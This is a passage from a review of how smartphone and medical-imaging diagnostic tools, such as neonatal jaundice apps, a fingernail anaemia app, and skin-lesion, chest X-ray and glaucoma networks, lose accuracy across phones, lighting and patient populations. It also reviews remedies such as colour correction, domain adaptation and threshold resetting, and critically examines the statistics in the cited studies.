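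The developers of Picterus, a Norwegian jaundice app, tried several approaches, and using a card was the only one accurate enough under varying light, according to *Iterative Development, Validation, and Certification of a Smartphone System*. Even with the card, the app's readings in the first pilot test had a correlation of 0.04 with the babies' blood values. The team concluded that it most needed to improve how people took the pictures.

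Flash subtraction removes the effect of the room's light without a card in the picture. The phone takes one picture with its flash or bright screen on and another with it off. Subtracting the second from the first leaves an image of the tissue lit only by the phone, and developers can measure the colour of the phone's light in advance. This works only with raw pixel values, which rise in proportion to the light. The exposure and the room's light must also stay the same between the two shots, and no pixel may reach its maximum value.

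The flash must be strong enough as well. Nixon, Outlaw and Leung (2020), in *Accurate device-independent colorimetric measurements using smartphones*, propose a check that an app can run on the spot:

signal-to-noise ratio = (with flash − without flash) / √(with flash + without flash)

Flash subtraction, which subtracts a photo taken without flash from one taken with it, is weakest in bright daylight. Each pair of photos gets a score, which is the pixel value added by the flash divided by the square root of the two photos' combined pixel values. The recommendation is to retake pairs that score below 3.4. If a dim room gives a pixel value of 1,000 and the flash adds 200, the score is 200 / √2,200, or 4.3. In a brighter room that gives 4,000, the same flash scores only 200 / √8,200, or 2.2, and the pair is unusable.

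Nixon and colleagues tested the method on colour charts with four phones, two from each of two models, in darkness, daylight and fluorescent light. They measured how far apart colours had to be for all four phones to identify 90 percent of them correctly. With the standard conversion of raw files, the distance was over 0.12 on a common colour scale. With subtraction and a separate calibration for each phone, it was under 0.05, and the type of light made little difference. They warn that one calibration per model would be less accurate, because phones of the same model also differ.

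In newborns the gain was smaller but clear. Outlaw and colleagues photographed the whites of the eyes of 51 babies in a London hospital. Subtraction raised the correlation between their estimate and the blood test from 0.56 to 0.75. Of the 49 babies with a blood result, 12 had no usable pair of pictures, mostly because it is hard to get a newborn to keep its eyes open and still. The app caught all nine babies above the level that calls for a blood test, but with so few babies the interval for its sensitivity runs from 70 to 100 percent, and the team had chosen the app's threshold using the same babies. Nearly all the pictures also came from one room with fluorescent lights, so the study hardly tested whether subtraction corrects for changes in lighting.

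A later trial tested the method in Ghana. *Validating a Sclera-Based Smartphone Application for Screening Jaundiced Newborns in Ghana* reports a correlation of 0.78 for the app, against 0.93 for a standard jaundice meter held to the skin. Among 336 babies without earlier treatment, the app found 74 of the 79 with severe jaundice and the meter found 76, according to Physics World's *smartphone app successfully detects jaundice in newborn babies*. This is good evidence that the method works in another country, but the trial used only one model of phone.

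### Jaundice apps from one country to the next

The Picterus jaundice app has the longest record across countries. Jiménez-Díaz, Gierman and colleagues tested it in Oaxaca, Mexico, and compared their results with those of five earlier studies (*Validation of a Mobile Health Device for Neonatal Jaundice Screening*, 2025). Every study tested whether the app could detect blood bilirubin of at least 250 micromoles per litre. The cutoff is the threshold each study used for the app's reading.

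| Study | Babies | App minus blood test, average | AUC | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, first | 302 | −0.2 | 0.92 | 225 |
| Norway, second | 201 | −9.7 | 0.89 | 214 |
| Mexico, earlier | 166 | −6.2 | 0.92 | 200 |
| Philippines | 69 | +15.5 | 0.89 | 184 |
| Nepal | 182 | +21.5 | 0.90 | 211 |
| Oaxaca | 164 | −14.7 | 0.87 | 202 |

The AUC hardly varies, so the app seems to rank babies about equally well in each study, but the cutoff ranges from 184 to 225. A hospital that used the first Norwegian cutoff might miss babies that its own cutoff would catch. Chance could explain part of the range, since the Oaxaca team chose its cutoff using the same babies it scored, and the other teams may have done the same. The cutoffs also don't rise with the average error. The app read too high in the Philippines, which should have led to a higher cutoff, but that study had the lowest. The studies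 used different phones and different versions of the card and the app, so the table can't isolate the effect of light.

In Oaxaca the staff used whichever of three phones was available, but the paper gives no results by phone. The app caught 24 of 28 severe cases and cleared 80 percent of the other babies. When the true level was above 250, its readings were 90 too low on average. Doctors who judged how far the yellow colour had spread down the body caught 26 of the severe cases and cleared 86 percent of the other babies. They were experienced paediatric staff, and a village health worker might do worse.

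Other teams restrict the conditions. Ngeow, Moosa and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Smartphone Application for Neonatal Jaundice Screening*, used a colour sticker and only the iPhone 12 in Singapore. On 194 babies recruited after the model was fixed, sensitivity was 100 percent, specificity 70 percent and AUC 0.89. The paper gives a confidence interval of 100 to 100 percent for sensitivity, apparently a Wald interval. However, the positive predictive value of 10 percent implies only about six severe cases, and with so few, the Wilson interval for sensitivity extends down to 61 percent. The team had also excluded 37 babies because their pictures were poor.

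*Agreement and diagnostic performance of a smartphone-based bilirubin assessment tool* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 for 121 babies in China, from a statistical model that combined the app's reading with the baby's age, maturity and birth weight. Age was a strong predictor. The app's own readings were mostly within 31 micromoles per litre of the blood test. Staff used a card, held the phone about 30 centimetres away and took pictures only in daylight or soft indoor light.

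None of these trials compared the same babies under different lamps. *Development of a mobile phone camera-based transcutaneous bilirubinometer for low-resource settings* (Harrison-Smith, Dumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a snap-on adapter that lights the skin with the phone's own flash instead of room light, but every user needs the adapter.

### Using texture instead of colour

In *Radiomic identification of anemia features in monochromatic conjunctiva photographs in school-age children*, Hong, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problem by removing colour from their photographs. They photographed the eyes of 565 children aged 5 to 15 at a Rwandan hospital, in room light or sunlight, with a Samsung Galaxy S22, a Galaxy A52 and a Google Pixel 6. The labels came from laboratory blood counts, and 56 percent of the pictures showed anaemic children.

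The software outlined the eyelid lining and the white of the eye, converted both to greyscale and calculated 1,078 measures of brightness pattern and texture. The approach assumes that anaemia also alters the small blood vessels. A small neural network using the 20 most informative measures had an AUC of 0.77 for the eyelid and 0.79 for the white of the eye.

The team split the data by child, but the intervals (0.76 to 0.79 for the eyelid) are too narrow because the 3,733 test pictures came from only 170 children. A standard approximation for 170 people gives about 0.70 to 0.84.

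Hong and colleagues conclude that the result doesn't depend on the phone, but they trained the network on pictures from all three phones and so never tested it on an unfamiliar one. Their statistical test doesn't support the conclusion either. They compared the phones with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by ranking their values, and got p = 0.368 for both the eyelid and the white of the eye. They almost certainly entered one AUC per phone, because the test always gives this p-value for three groups with one value each. The ranks are 1, 2 and 3, the test statistic is 2, and p = e⁻¹ = 0.368. AUCs of 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 would have produced the same p-value.

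Grey pictures still depend partly on the light and the camera. Blood vessels stand out mainly in green and blue, so a lamp that emits less of both lowers their contrast in the grey version too. Texture also depends on fine detail, and the smallest detail the three phones could resolve ranged from 110 to 172 micrometres. A fair test would train the model on pictures from two of the phones, test it on pictures from the third, and compare it with a colour-based model trained on the same pictures.

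### Controlled light is not enough

Even steady light can't help if the picture contains too little information. *Feasibility of a Noncontact Photoplethysmography–Based Mobile App for Noninvasive Hemoglobin Monitoring* (2026) describes a test in Milan of an app that estimates haemoglobin from a 90-second front-camera video of the face, using tiny colour changes in the cheek as blood pulses through it. The team standardised the room's light and compared the app with blood counts in 555 adults.

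The app flagged 6.4 percent of the anaemic people (its sensitivity) and 11 percent of the healthy ones, so a positive result made anaemia less likely. The abstract gives an accuracy of 75 percent and an AUC of 0.70, which make the app look modestly successful. Its haemoglobin estimates had a correlation of only 0.12 with the blood test, and their typical error was 1.9 grams per decilitre. Assigning everyone the average haemoglobin would have reduced that error to 1.5.

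The figures also conflict. The paper reports 57 anaemic people, or 10 percent, but its accuracy and predictive values fit a share of about 17 percent. Calling every participant healthy would have been right 83 to 90 percent of the time, depending on which share is correct. The AUC of 0.70 is hard to reconcile with these figures and shouldn't count as evidence that the app can screen for anaemia.

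*AnemiaVision* (2026) reports 95.8 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.98 for a network that detects anemia from photos of eyelids and fingernails. All the photos were taken with Android phones in indoor light, so the test doesn't show how well the tool would work outdoors.

A model can also use lighting as a shortcut when it differs between patients and healthy people. For *Development and early feasibility testing of machine-learning algorithms* (2026), Hefner, Stoffers and colleagues photographed the eyelids and fingernails of 367 patients with blood cancers and related diseases in Leipzig, and of 184 healthy blood donors. They photographed the patients in a room with only artificial light and the donors under variable light. Their best model estimated haemoglobin with a typical error of 1.02 millimoles per litre, or about 1.6 grams per decilitre.

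The model may have relied partly on the room's lighting instead of signs of anaemia. The team used a white background to calibrate the colours, which should weaken this shortcut but may not remove it. Scoring the 367 patients separately would show how well the model performs when every picture was taken in the same light.

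## When the people change

Even with the same phone and lamp, a tool can fail when the people it examines differ from those in its training pictures. Age affects both how a nail looks and what a haemoglobin reading means. The World Health Organization (WHO) counts men as anaemic below 13 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood (g/dl), but children under five only below 11. Darker skin can reduce the contrast around a lesion, and henna and nail polish hide the nail bed. Accuracy also varies with how severe the disease is and with how many people have conditions that resemble it, such as white marks on a nail that can pass for the pallor of anaemia. This is called the spectrum effect. The mix of people also depends on how they came to be examined, for example as hospital patients or as pupils of a village school.

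Some of the most useful evidence comes from an anaemia app that analyses photographs of fingernails, because three teams tested it on very different people with the same model of phone.

### The first test, on hospital patients in Atlanta

In *Smartphone app for non-invasive detection of anemia using only patient-sourced photos* (2018), Mannino, Myers and colleagues chose the nail bed because it contains little melanin, the skin's pigment, so most of its colour comes from blood. The user marks a small square on each of four nails. A formula multiplies the colour values and the data the phone stores with each picture by fixed weights, then adds the results. The team fitted the weights to laboratory blood counts.

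The researchers used an iPhone 5s to photograph 337 people, of whom 265 were patients and 72 were healthy volunteers. Almost half had sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, and haemoglobin ranged from 5.9 to 16.8 g/dl. One person carried out all the tests in similarly lit rooms, and the researchers excluded people with discoloured or covered nails.

The team fitted the formula on 237 people and tested it on the other 100. The app's average error was small, and about 95 percent of its errors lay within 2.4 g/dl of that average. The app flagged 97 percent of the people whose haemoglobin was below 12.5 g/dl (confidence interval 89 to 100 percent). At a cutoff of 11 g/dl, its sensitivity was 92 percent and its specificity 76 percent.

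These figures are too favourable, because the team split the 337 people at random 1,000 times and reported the most accurate result. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 test groups would have a range about a fifth narrower than a typical one, so a typical group would have given about ±3.0 g/dl instead of ±2.4.

### The same model of phone in Bihar

In *Smartphone-based point-of-care anemia screening in rural Bihar in India*, Haggenmüller, Bogler and colleagues (2023) tested the app in one of Bihar's poorest districts. They were planning a trial of iron supplements in preschools and wanted to avoid pricking the fingers of several thousand children, as they explain in *Measuring hemoglobin levels by taking pictures of fingernail beds with a smartphone*. They also used the iPhone 5s, so a change of phone model can't explain their results.

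The first group was 272 people, mostly adults, at a private clinic. Some were patients whose doctors had ordered blood tests, and others were relatives who had come with them. According to the laboratory results, 123 were anaemic.

The app flagged 63 of these 123, a sensitivity of 51 percent, and cleared 62 of the other 149, a specificity of 42 percent. It therefore flagged a larger share of the people without anaemia than of those with it. The range of its errors was ±4.43 g/dl. Haemoglobin in this group averaged 12.6 g/dl with a standard deviation of 1.88, so an app that always displayed 12.6 would have had a smaller error range, ±3.7 g/dl.

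The app ranked people poorly, with an AUC of 0.65 for men and 0.50 for women, which is no better than chance. Its readings averaged 1.3 g/dl too low for men, 0.9 too high for women and 2.1 too high for people with moderate or severe anaemia. Errors like these arise when readings scatter around the same middle value whatever the true haemoglobin level is.

Yet readings from five photographs of the same hand were consistent, with an agreement score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Most of the error must therefore have come from something that stayed the same between photographs, such as the person's nails, the light in the room or the way the operator worked.

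Discoloured nails can't have been the main cause of the errors. Henna, remnants of polish, injuries and illness had marked many patients' nails, and 105 of the 259 patients whose nails the team graded fell outside the two cleanest categories. But among the 154 patients with the cleanest nails, the range was still ±4.19, with a sensitivity of 42 percent and a specificity of 49 percent. Refusing to read discoloured nails, as the developers had done in Atlanta, would have left two in five of the 259 patients without a result.

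The second group was 179 children aged two to seven in five village preschools, where the team measured every child present. The reference standard was the HemoCue Hb 301, a handheld meter that needs a drop of blood. The app's haemoglobin readings were 1.3 g/dl too high on average, so it flagged only 9 of the 43 anaemic children, though it correctly cleared 127 of the other 136. The threshold was partly to blame, but changing it would still have left a poor test, because the AUC was 0.62 for children under five and 0.68 for older ones.

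### What retraining changed

The app's developers then refitted the formula to their American data combined with clinic pictures from Bihar, using only the cleanest nails. They tried many random divisions of the data and kept the best version of the formula. Haggenmüller and colleagues tested it on pictures of 160 of the preschool children, which the developers had not used. The range of errors was ±2.25 g/dl, and the team concluded that the app was now accurate enough for screening.

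The headline improvement, from ±4.43 to ±2.25, compares adults at a clinic with small children. For the same 160 children, the old version had a range of ±3.14 and an average error of 1.44. Retraining reduced this offset to 0.25 but hardly helped to find anaemia. The new version flagged 8 of the 40 anaemic children, compared with 7 for the old one, and its false alarms rose from 7 to 12.

Both results are possible because the children's haemoglobin varied so little. Its standard deviation was about 1.1 g/dl, so an app that always displayed the average would have had a range of about ±2.2 g/dl, slightly better than the retrained app. In the first Atlanta test, the correlation of 0.82 between app and laboratory implies that always displaying the average would have given roughly ±4.2 g/dl. The app achieved ±2.4 g/dl there, so it had extracted a good deal of information from the nails. It extracted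 very little in the preschools, where its range was almost the same, and Haggenmüller and colleagues were wrong to treat the two results as equivalent.

The study can't show why the app failed, because the operators, lighting, nails, and patients' ages and illnesses all differed from those in Atlanta. The main text reports no measurements of the lighting.

### Back in Atlanta, with refugees

A test in the app's home city suggests that the problem wasn't specific to India. *Non-invasive hemoglobin measurement devices require refinement to match diagnostic performance* (Young, Raines and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that enrolled 299 refugees at their health check after arriving in the United States. They came from 20 countries, most often Congo and Afghanistan. Staff photographed their nails with an iPhone 5s and a Samsung Galaxy S7, indoors, away from windows and with the flash on.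 The analysis covered 289 people, 36 of them anaemic.

The table compares the tests of the app. The first row uses a limit of 11 g/dl for everyone, and the others use the WHO's limits for each age and sex. "Constant guess" is the range an app would achieve by always showing the group's average.

| People tested | Anaemic | Range of errors, g/dl | Constant guess | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
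| Atlanta, patients and volunteers | About half | ±2.4 | ±4.2 | 92% | 76% |
| Atlanta, refugees, iPhone | 12% | ±4.0 | ±3.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Atlanta, refugees, Samsung | 12% | ±4.0 | ±3.5 | 36% | 68% |
| Bihar, clinic | 45% | ±4.4 | ±3.7 | 51% | 42% |
| Bihar, preschools | 24% | ±3.5 | ±2.2 | 21% | 93% |
| Bihar, preschools, retrained app | 25% | ±2.25 | ±2.2 | 20% | 90% |

In every group after the first, guessing the same value for everyone would have given a range at least as narrow as the app's. Young and colleagues suggest that the developers had fitted the formula too closely to their own patients. They add that the version they tested was meant for children, but 60 percent of the refugees were adults.

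### Mild anaemia is hard to detect with any test

Some of the lost sensitivity comes from a change in the people tested, not from the app. Suppose the app's errors had stayed as small as in the first test, with a standard deviation of 1.2 g/dl, and it flagged everyone it measured below 12. It would flag a woman whose true hemoglobin is 8 more than 99 percent of the time, but a woman whose true hemoglobin is 11.5 only about 66 percent of the time.

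The refugee study shows this spectrum effect even with instruments much more accurate than the app. Of the 36 anaemic people, 25 had mild anaemia. The team also tested two HemoCue meters on blood from the same people. More than 90 percent of the meters' readings fell within 1 g/dl of the laboratory's, compared with about a third of the app's, but one meter detected only 54 percent of the anaemic people and the other 67 percent.

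The app's 64 percent sensitivity on the iPhone therefore doesn't prove that it failed, especially since the interval for 36 people runs from 48 to 78 percent. Its low specificity is stronger evidence of failure. Both meters correctly classified 98 percent of the healthy refugees, but the app did so for only 48 percent, so 131 of the 154 people it flagged were healthy. Mild disease can't explain those false positives, or why the app in Bihar gave readings that were far too high for people with moderate and severe anaemia.

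### What the developers reported later

By late 2022 the formula was based on 1,479 pictures from hospital wards, primary care, a geriatric clinic, a refugee clinic and a blood donation centre. Mannino, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical and real-world evaluation of a “fingernail selfie” smartphone app*, tested it on pictures that trained staff took of 35 people with chronic kidney disease. The typical error was 1.70 g/dl, which corresponds to a range of about ±3.3 g/dl around the true value.

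The developers attribute most of the remaining error to differences between users: their bodies, phones, lighting and photo technique. For each patient, they averaged the app's error over four visits with blood tests and subtracted that average from later readings. This cut the typical error to 0.97, but a screening service can't use the method because the people it screens haven't had those blood tests.

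*Real-world Implementation of a Noninvasive, AI-augmented, Anemia-Screening Smartphone App* (Mannino and Sullivan, 2025) reports the most favourable result. Among 9,061 American users who entered a laboratory result, the app had a sensitivity of 89 percent and a specificity of 93 percent at a haemoglobin cutoff of 12.5 g/dl. Chapman University, where one of the researchers works, says the app has more than 200,000 users, so fewer than 5 percent entered a result.

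These people selected themselves. They had recently had a blood test, and those who already knew the result could have retaken a picture that gave a very different reading. Before any personal correction, the average error was 0.69 g/dl for self-reporting users with known anaemia and 1.36 g/dl for the kidney patients, whose pictures trained staff had taken. Differences between the patients could explain that gap, but so could selective reporting. The app has changed since 2019 and may well have improved. The senior researcher, Wilbur Lam, is a co-founder and the chief medical officer of Sanguina, which licenses the app (Emory University, 2025). An independent test of everyone who walks into a clinic would be much stronger evidence.

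### Skin tone

The developers expected skin tone to matter little, since nail beds contain little pigment. In 100 people, Mannino and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between the lightness of the skin beside the nail and the app's error, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.32. Even a low correlation would show only that readings aren't consistently higher or lower on darker skin. The errors could still be larger in both directions. Among the refugees, the iPhone version's average error differed between ethnic groups and the Samsung version's between regions of origin, but Young and colleagues warn that the differences were small and the readings widely scattered.

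A tool that diagnoses skin lesions has to recognise them against the pigment of the surrounding skin. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined studies published between 2020 and 2025. Six of these reported results separately by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The pooled AUC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. If scores for lesions with and without the disease are normally distributed with equal spread, and the threshold makes the false-positive and false-negative rates equal, these AUCs correspond to about 81 percent correct in lighter skin and 74 percent in darker skin.

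The direction of the gap is plausible, because large public collections consist mostly of images of lighter skin, but its size is uncertain. Tjiu and Lu describe the comparison as exploratory and did not correct for the number of subgroups they examined. Their rules allowed them to infer skin tone from a country and counted Taiwan as types III to IV, which spans the line between the two groups. However, they pooled only studies that reported separate results for each group. They also searched without language restrictions but then listed non-English papers among the exclusions.

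Some of the gap may come from where the pictures were taken. In the same analysis, AUC was 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 in smartphone settings. If more of the pictures of darker skin came from phones, or showed different diseases, the comparison would mix those effects with the effect of skin tone.

Testing directly whether a model works across skin tones requires photographs with reliable labels for both diagnosis and skin tone. Fitzpatrick17k labels both, but its duplicate images and conflicting diagnoses make it poorly suited to this test. A cleaner comparison would use photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses for every skin type, taken with the same cameras and covering a similar mix of diseases.

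An overall score can hide such a gap. Suppose a test includes 950 people with lighter skin and 50 with darker skin, and the tool is right about 817 of the first group and 33 of the second. Its overall accuracy is 85 percent, but its accuracy is 86 percent for people with lighter skin and 66 percent for people with darker skin. Even if a study reported the 66 percent figure, the estimate would be imprecise, because with only 50 people its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 52 to 78 percent.

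### From adults to children

*From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, October 2026) is a larger test of a change in age, using chest X-rays. It compared eight networks, six of them foundation models. The researchers fine-tuned each one on a collection of adult X-rays, then tested it on other adults and on a separate collection of children's X-rays. The networks had to recognise pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumours, other diseases and the absence of any finding.

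All eight models did worse on children. The best model's average AUC fell from about 0.92 to 0.79. On average, AUC fell by 0.22 when the team trained only a new final layer and by 0.17 when it retrained all the weights. With only a new final layer, one medical foundation model fell from 0.81 to 0.39, so it tended to rank children with a condition below those without it.

Some networks' results varied much more from run to run on unfamiliar images, as in the retinal experiment with different random starts. Over three runs of a fully retrained DenseNet-121, the AUC averaged 0.88 on adults, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and 0.66 on children, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

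The drop can't be attributed to age alone, because the collections differ in other ways. Three radiologists labelled each adult training picture, and a disease counted as present if any of them reported it, whereas only one radiologist labelled each child's picture. Some conditions were also rare in the children, which makes their AUCs imprecise. Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of age from the effects of equipment and other differences between the collections, but they cite an earlier pneumonia study with a similar drop, from 0.95 in adults to 0.82 in children.

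### The phone or the people?

Ahmed and colleagues concluded from their cervical photographs that a new device matters more than a new country. The fingernail app failed on new people even with the same model of phone, which seems to contradict this conclusion. But the first result was the best of 1,000, which exaggerated the drop, and the operators and lighting changed along with the people.

The refugee study allows a cleaner comparison, because staff photographed the same people with both phones. Switching from the iPhone to the Samsung raised the average reading by 0.9 g/dl, lowered sensitivity from 64 to 36 percent and raised specificity from 48 to 68 percent. The range of errors stayed at ±4.0 g/dl, so the switch mainly shifted the readings relative to the threshold. The readings matched the blood count poorly on both phones, and correcting for the phone would not have made the app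 reliable.

A new device probably does more harm than a new population when the training set covers many kinds of people but few cameras, and the sign of disease looks much the same in everyone. The cervical network roughly fits this description. Its training images came from women in several countries but only two families of camera, and it could respond to traces of a camera's processing that a simple colour formula would miss.

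A model probably loses more accuracy on new people when the sign is a slight shade of colour that also varies among healthy people, and when the training patients came from one city's hospitals. Both were true of the fingernail app. A drop in haemoglobin of 1 or 2 g/dl may change the colour of a nail bed less than nail colour normally varies between healthy people.

Both explanations were proposed after the results were known. To test them, a team could photograph each person with both phones, as suggested for the invented clinic, but in two places. Comparing the same phone's results across the two places would measure the combined effect of everything that differs between them. To attribute that effect to the people, the team would have to use the same lamp and operators in both places.

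## What reduces the loss

A developer can try to reduce a loss without knowing whether the phone, the lamp or the patients caused it. The remedies differ mainly in what the new clinic has to supply. Some need nothing, some need photographs without diagnoses, and some need photographs of patients the clinic has also examined with the reference standard.

### Standardising the picture

The cheapest remedies change only the software. Preprocessing corrects every picture for differences between cameras, both in training and in use. Augmentation randomly varies the training pictures so the network can't rely on a particular brightness or tint.

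Researchers can photograph the same mosquito wing with two devices, which allows a clean test of how a change of camera affects accuracy. Nolte, Baumbach and colleagues (2025), in *Potentials and limitations in the application of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 3,027 wing pictures from 793 mosquitoes of four species, taken with a microscope camera and with an iPhone behind a macro lens. They trained networks on pictures from one device and tested them on pictures from the other. When they only resized the pictures, accuracy fell by 75 percentage points for networks trained on microscope pictures and by 62 points for those trained on phone pictures, to between 23 and 34 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent. Augmentation alone recovered only part of the loss.

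The full procedure also cut the wing out of its background, turned it level, converted it to grey and increased the contrast of the veins. The drops then shrank to 8 and 2 points. These drops are probably slightly too small, because the test included wings whose pictures from the first device had been used in training, and two aligned grey pictures of the same wing look much alike. But a later test used 86 new wings and networks trained on three devices. Balanced accuracy was 96 percent both with a microscope used in training and with a camera that was not.

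Preprocessing did not solve the problem when each species was photographed with only one device. Researchers trained networks on two species photographed with a microscope and two photographed with a phone, then tested them on pictures of each species taken with the other device. Without preprocessing, the networks got every picture wrong. With the full procedure, they got 36 percent of the phone pictures and 19 percent of the microscope pictures right. A clinic that photographs ill and healthy people with different phones therefore can't rely on software to correct for the difference.

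Wings also suit this processing better than most signs of disease. The useful information in wing veins is their shape, so converting the images to grey loses no useful information, whereas an anaemia tool usually has to keep the colour and may need a colour card to standardise it.

Errors caused by careless preprocessing can be mistaken for an effect of the camera. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) tested a network trained to measure fetal heads in hospital ultrasound images on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. Its average error was 2.3 millimetres on the hospital images. The handheld images were tall and the network expected wide ones, so resizing them to fit squashed the heads, and the error rose to 49 millimetres. Keeping the proportions when resizing reduced it to 16 millimetres. A phone tool trained on landscape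 photographs could have the same problem with portrait ones.

### Colour correction in a glaucoma test

For photographs in which colour matters, the most useful comparison is a study of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) fine-tuned five standard networks on one of three public collections of retinal photographs and tested them on the other two. The average AUC was 0.91 on held-back images from the training collection and 0.70 on the other two. Specificity fell from 87 to 51 percent and sensitivity from 83 to 73 percent. The collections have no patient identifiers, so the training and held-back images may include the same patients, which may have inflated the results on the held-back images.

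The team then retrained the networks with five changes to the pictures. These are the results on the unfamiliar collections:

| Change | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.702 | 73% | 51% |
| Grey-world correction | 0.696 | 72% | 51% |
| Stronger local contrast | 0.712 | 69% | 56% |
| Subtracting the local background | 0.733 | 69% | 62% |
| Matching colours to the training set | 0.755 | 65% | 67% |
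| Strong colour augmentation | 0.754 | 61% | 73% |

Colour matching represents each picture on one lightness scale and two colour scales, then shifts and stretches each scale until its average and spread match the typical values in the training collection. Beyond those values, it needs only the new picture. Colour matching and strong colour augmentation each recovered about a quarter of the lost AUC, which suggests that the look of the pictures caused part of the loss. Both also lowered sensitivity, so a screening service that adopted either one without resetting the threshold would miss more glaucoma.

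None of the changes helped on a fourth collection, where the AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50. The move to new pictures can't fully explain this, because networks trained on that collection reached only 0.52. Its labels may depend on something that isn't visible at the optic nerve, or the team's cropping may have removed relevant details. If no remedy works on a clinic's pictures, the clinic should check whether any network can learn the task from them.

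### Building in medical knowledge

Single-source domain generalisation aims to train a model on one image collection so that it works on others. One approach is to base the classification on signs that doctors use. Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy*, trained a detector to find bleeding, fatty deposits and other lesions in retinal photographs. A simple classifier then graded the disease from those findings, and the team combined its output with that of an ordinary neural network.

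After training on one collection, the ordinary network was right 54 percent of the time on three others, and the combination was right 59 percent of the time (the paper reports 59.9, but its three results average 59.2). With a different training collection, the lesion classifier alone did best, at 67 percent against 57 for the network. These are gains, but the lesion classifier had scored 85 percent on held-back pictures from the first collection. Experts also had to mark lesions in about 500 images to train the detector.

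### Adapting to unlabelled pictures

A new clinic can collect photographs much faster than it can collect biopsies or blood counts. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses such photographs during training, alongside the labelled ones from the old clinic. It minimises a sum:

loss = error on the old, labelled pictures + λ × difference between the features of old and new pictures

The second term favours features that look alike in both places, and λ sets its weight. This can make the model worse when the share of ill people differs between the two places. If half of the original patients were ill and 2 percent of the new ones are, matching the two sets of features could move healthy people's features towards those of ill people.

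*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested ten adaptation methods on eleven transfers between collections of brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. Each transfer produced about 1,500 versions of the network. The best version had an average balanced accuracy of 84.5 percent, close to the 87.5 percent of networks trained on labelled images from the new place.

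But a clinic without labels can't tell which version is best. The team tried 13 rules for choosing one without labels, and none was reliable. Some ranked the versions in roughly reverse order. The best rule for each transfer picked versions that averaged 78.2 percent, but finding that rule required labels. The team also chose versions using a small labelled sample (25 brain scans or 5 percent of the other images) and reached 79.5 percent. The gap to 84.5 percent is partly due to luck, because that figure comes from picking the best of 1,500 scores on the same images. Even so, a clinic that adapts a network without labels can't tell how well it works.

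Test-time adaptation adjusts a network after training, without access to the pictures it was trained on. Many methods do this by lowering the network's entropy, a measure of how undecided its answers are. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Moving a score from 0.6 to 0.95 lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.20 whether or not the person is ill, so the method can make a wrong answer more confident. *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual methods also assume one label per picture and ignore that some diseases tend to occur together.

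The results are erratic. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied four such methods to ten transfers in which a network outlines organs, tumours or parts of the eye. Each method made six or seven of the ten worse. One method raised the overlap with the true outline from 0.38 to 0.71 (1 is perfect) on one retinal collection, but two methods lowered it from 0.74 to zero on another. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compared 20 methods on seven types of image and found that none was best everywhere. Several did much worse when the device or clinic changed greatly, which is when a clinic would most want help.

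Unlabelled pictures seem more useful for preparing a network before it learns the medical task. *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the task of outlining children's wrist bones in images from a new ultrasound probe. One network first learned to fill in hidden parts of 22,289 unlabelled images from that probe, and another learned to recognise altered copies of the same image. Both were then trained on labelled images from the old probe, and their results were combined. The overlap between predicted and labelled outlines rose from 0.66 to 0.72, compared with 0.78 for a network trained on labelled images from the new probe. Unlabelled images closed about half of the gap, though the test covered only 17 patients. Some of the remaining gap may reflect differences in labelling, because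 a medical student labelled the new images and an experienced sonographer the old ones.

### Resetting the threshold

If labelled photographs from some local patients are available, the simplest step is to choose a new threshold without retraining the network. This fixes a threshold failure, as in the invented example of phone A, but not a ranking failure.

Rahman and colleagues reset the threshold using 10 percent of each new collection, or 48 to 70 images. Specificity rose from 51 to 67 percent, but sensitivity fell from 73 to 61 percent. Balanced accuracy rose from 62 to 64 percent, a gain that could be due to chance. Using 30 percent of the images raised it by less than one more point. At a realistic glaucoma prevalence of 3.5 percent, only about 6 percent of the people flagged would have the disease.

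The team chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is a poor rule for screening. A screening service could require 90 percent sensitivity instead. But if the scores of people with and without the condition form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 allows a specificity of only about 30 percent, so the tool would send about 70 percent of healthy people for examination.

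Such a sample also contains too few ill patients to set a threshold for a chosen sensitivity. If a threshold catches 22 of 24 ill local patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 74 to 98 percent. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 83 to 94 percent.

For a tool that reports a measurement, the equivalent step is to add a constant. In ten of the handheld ultrasound patients, the sonographer measured the head on the same image as the network, and the network's measurement was lower every time, by 8.1 millimetres on average. Gao and colleagues estimated the correction from nine patients, applied it to the tenth, and repeated this for each patient. The average error fell to 3.5 millimetres, which is about the difference expected when one person measures the same image twice.

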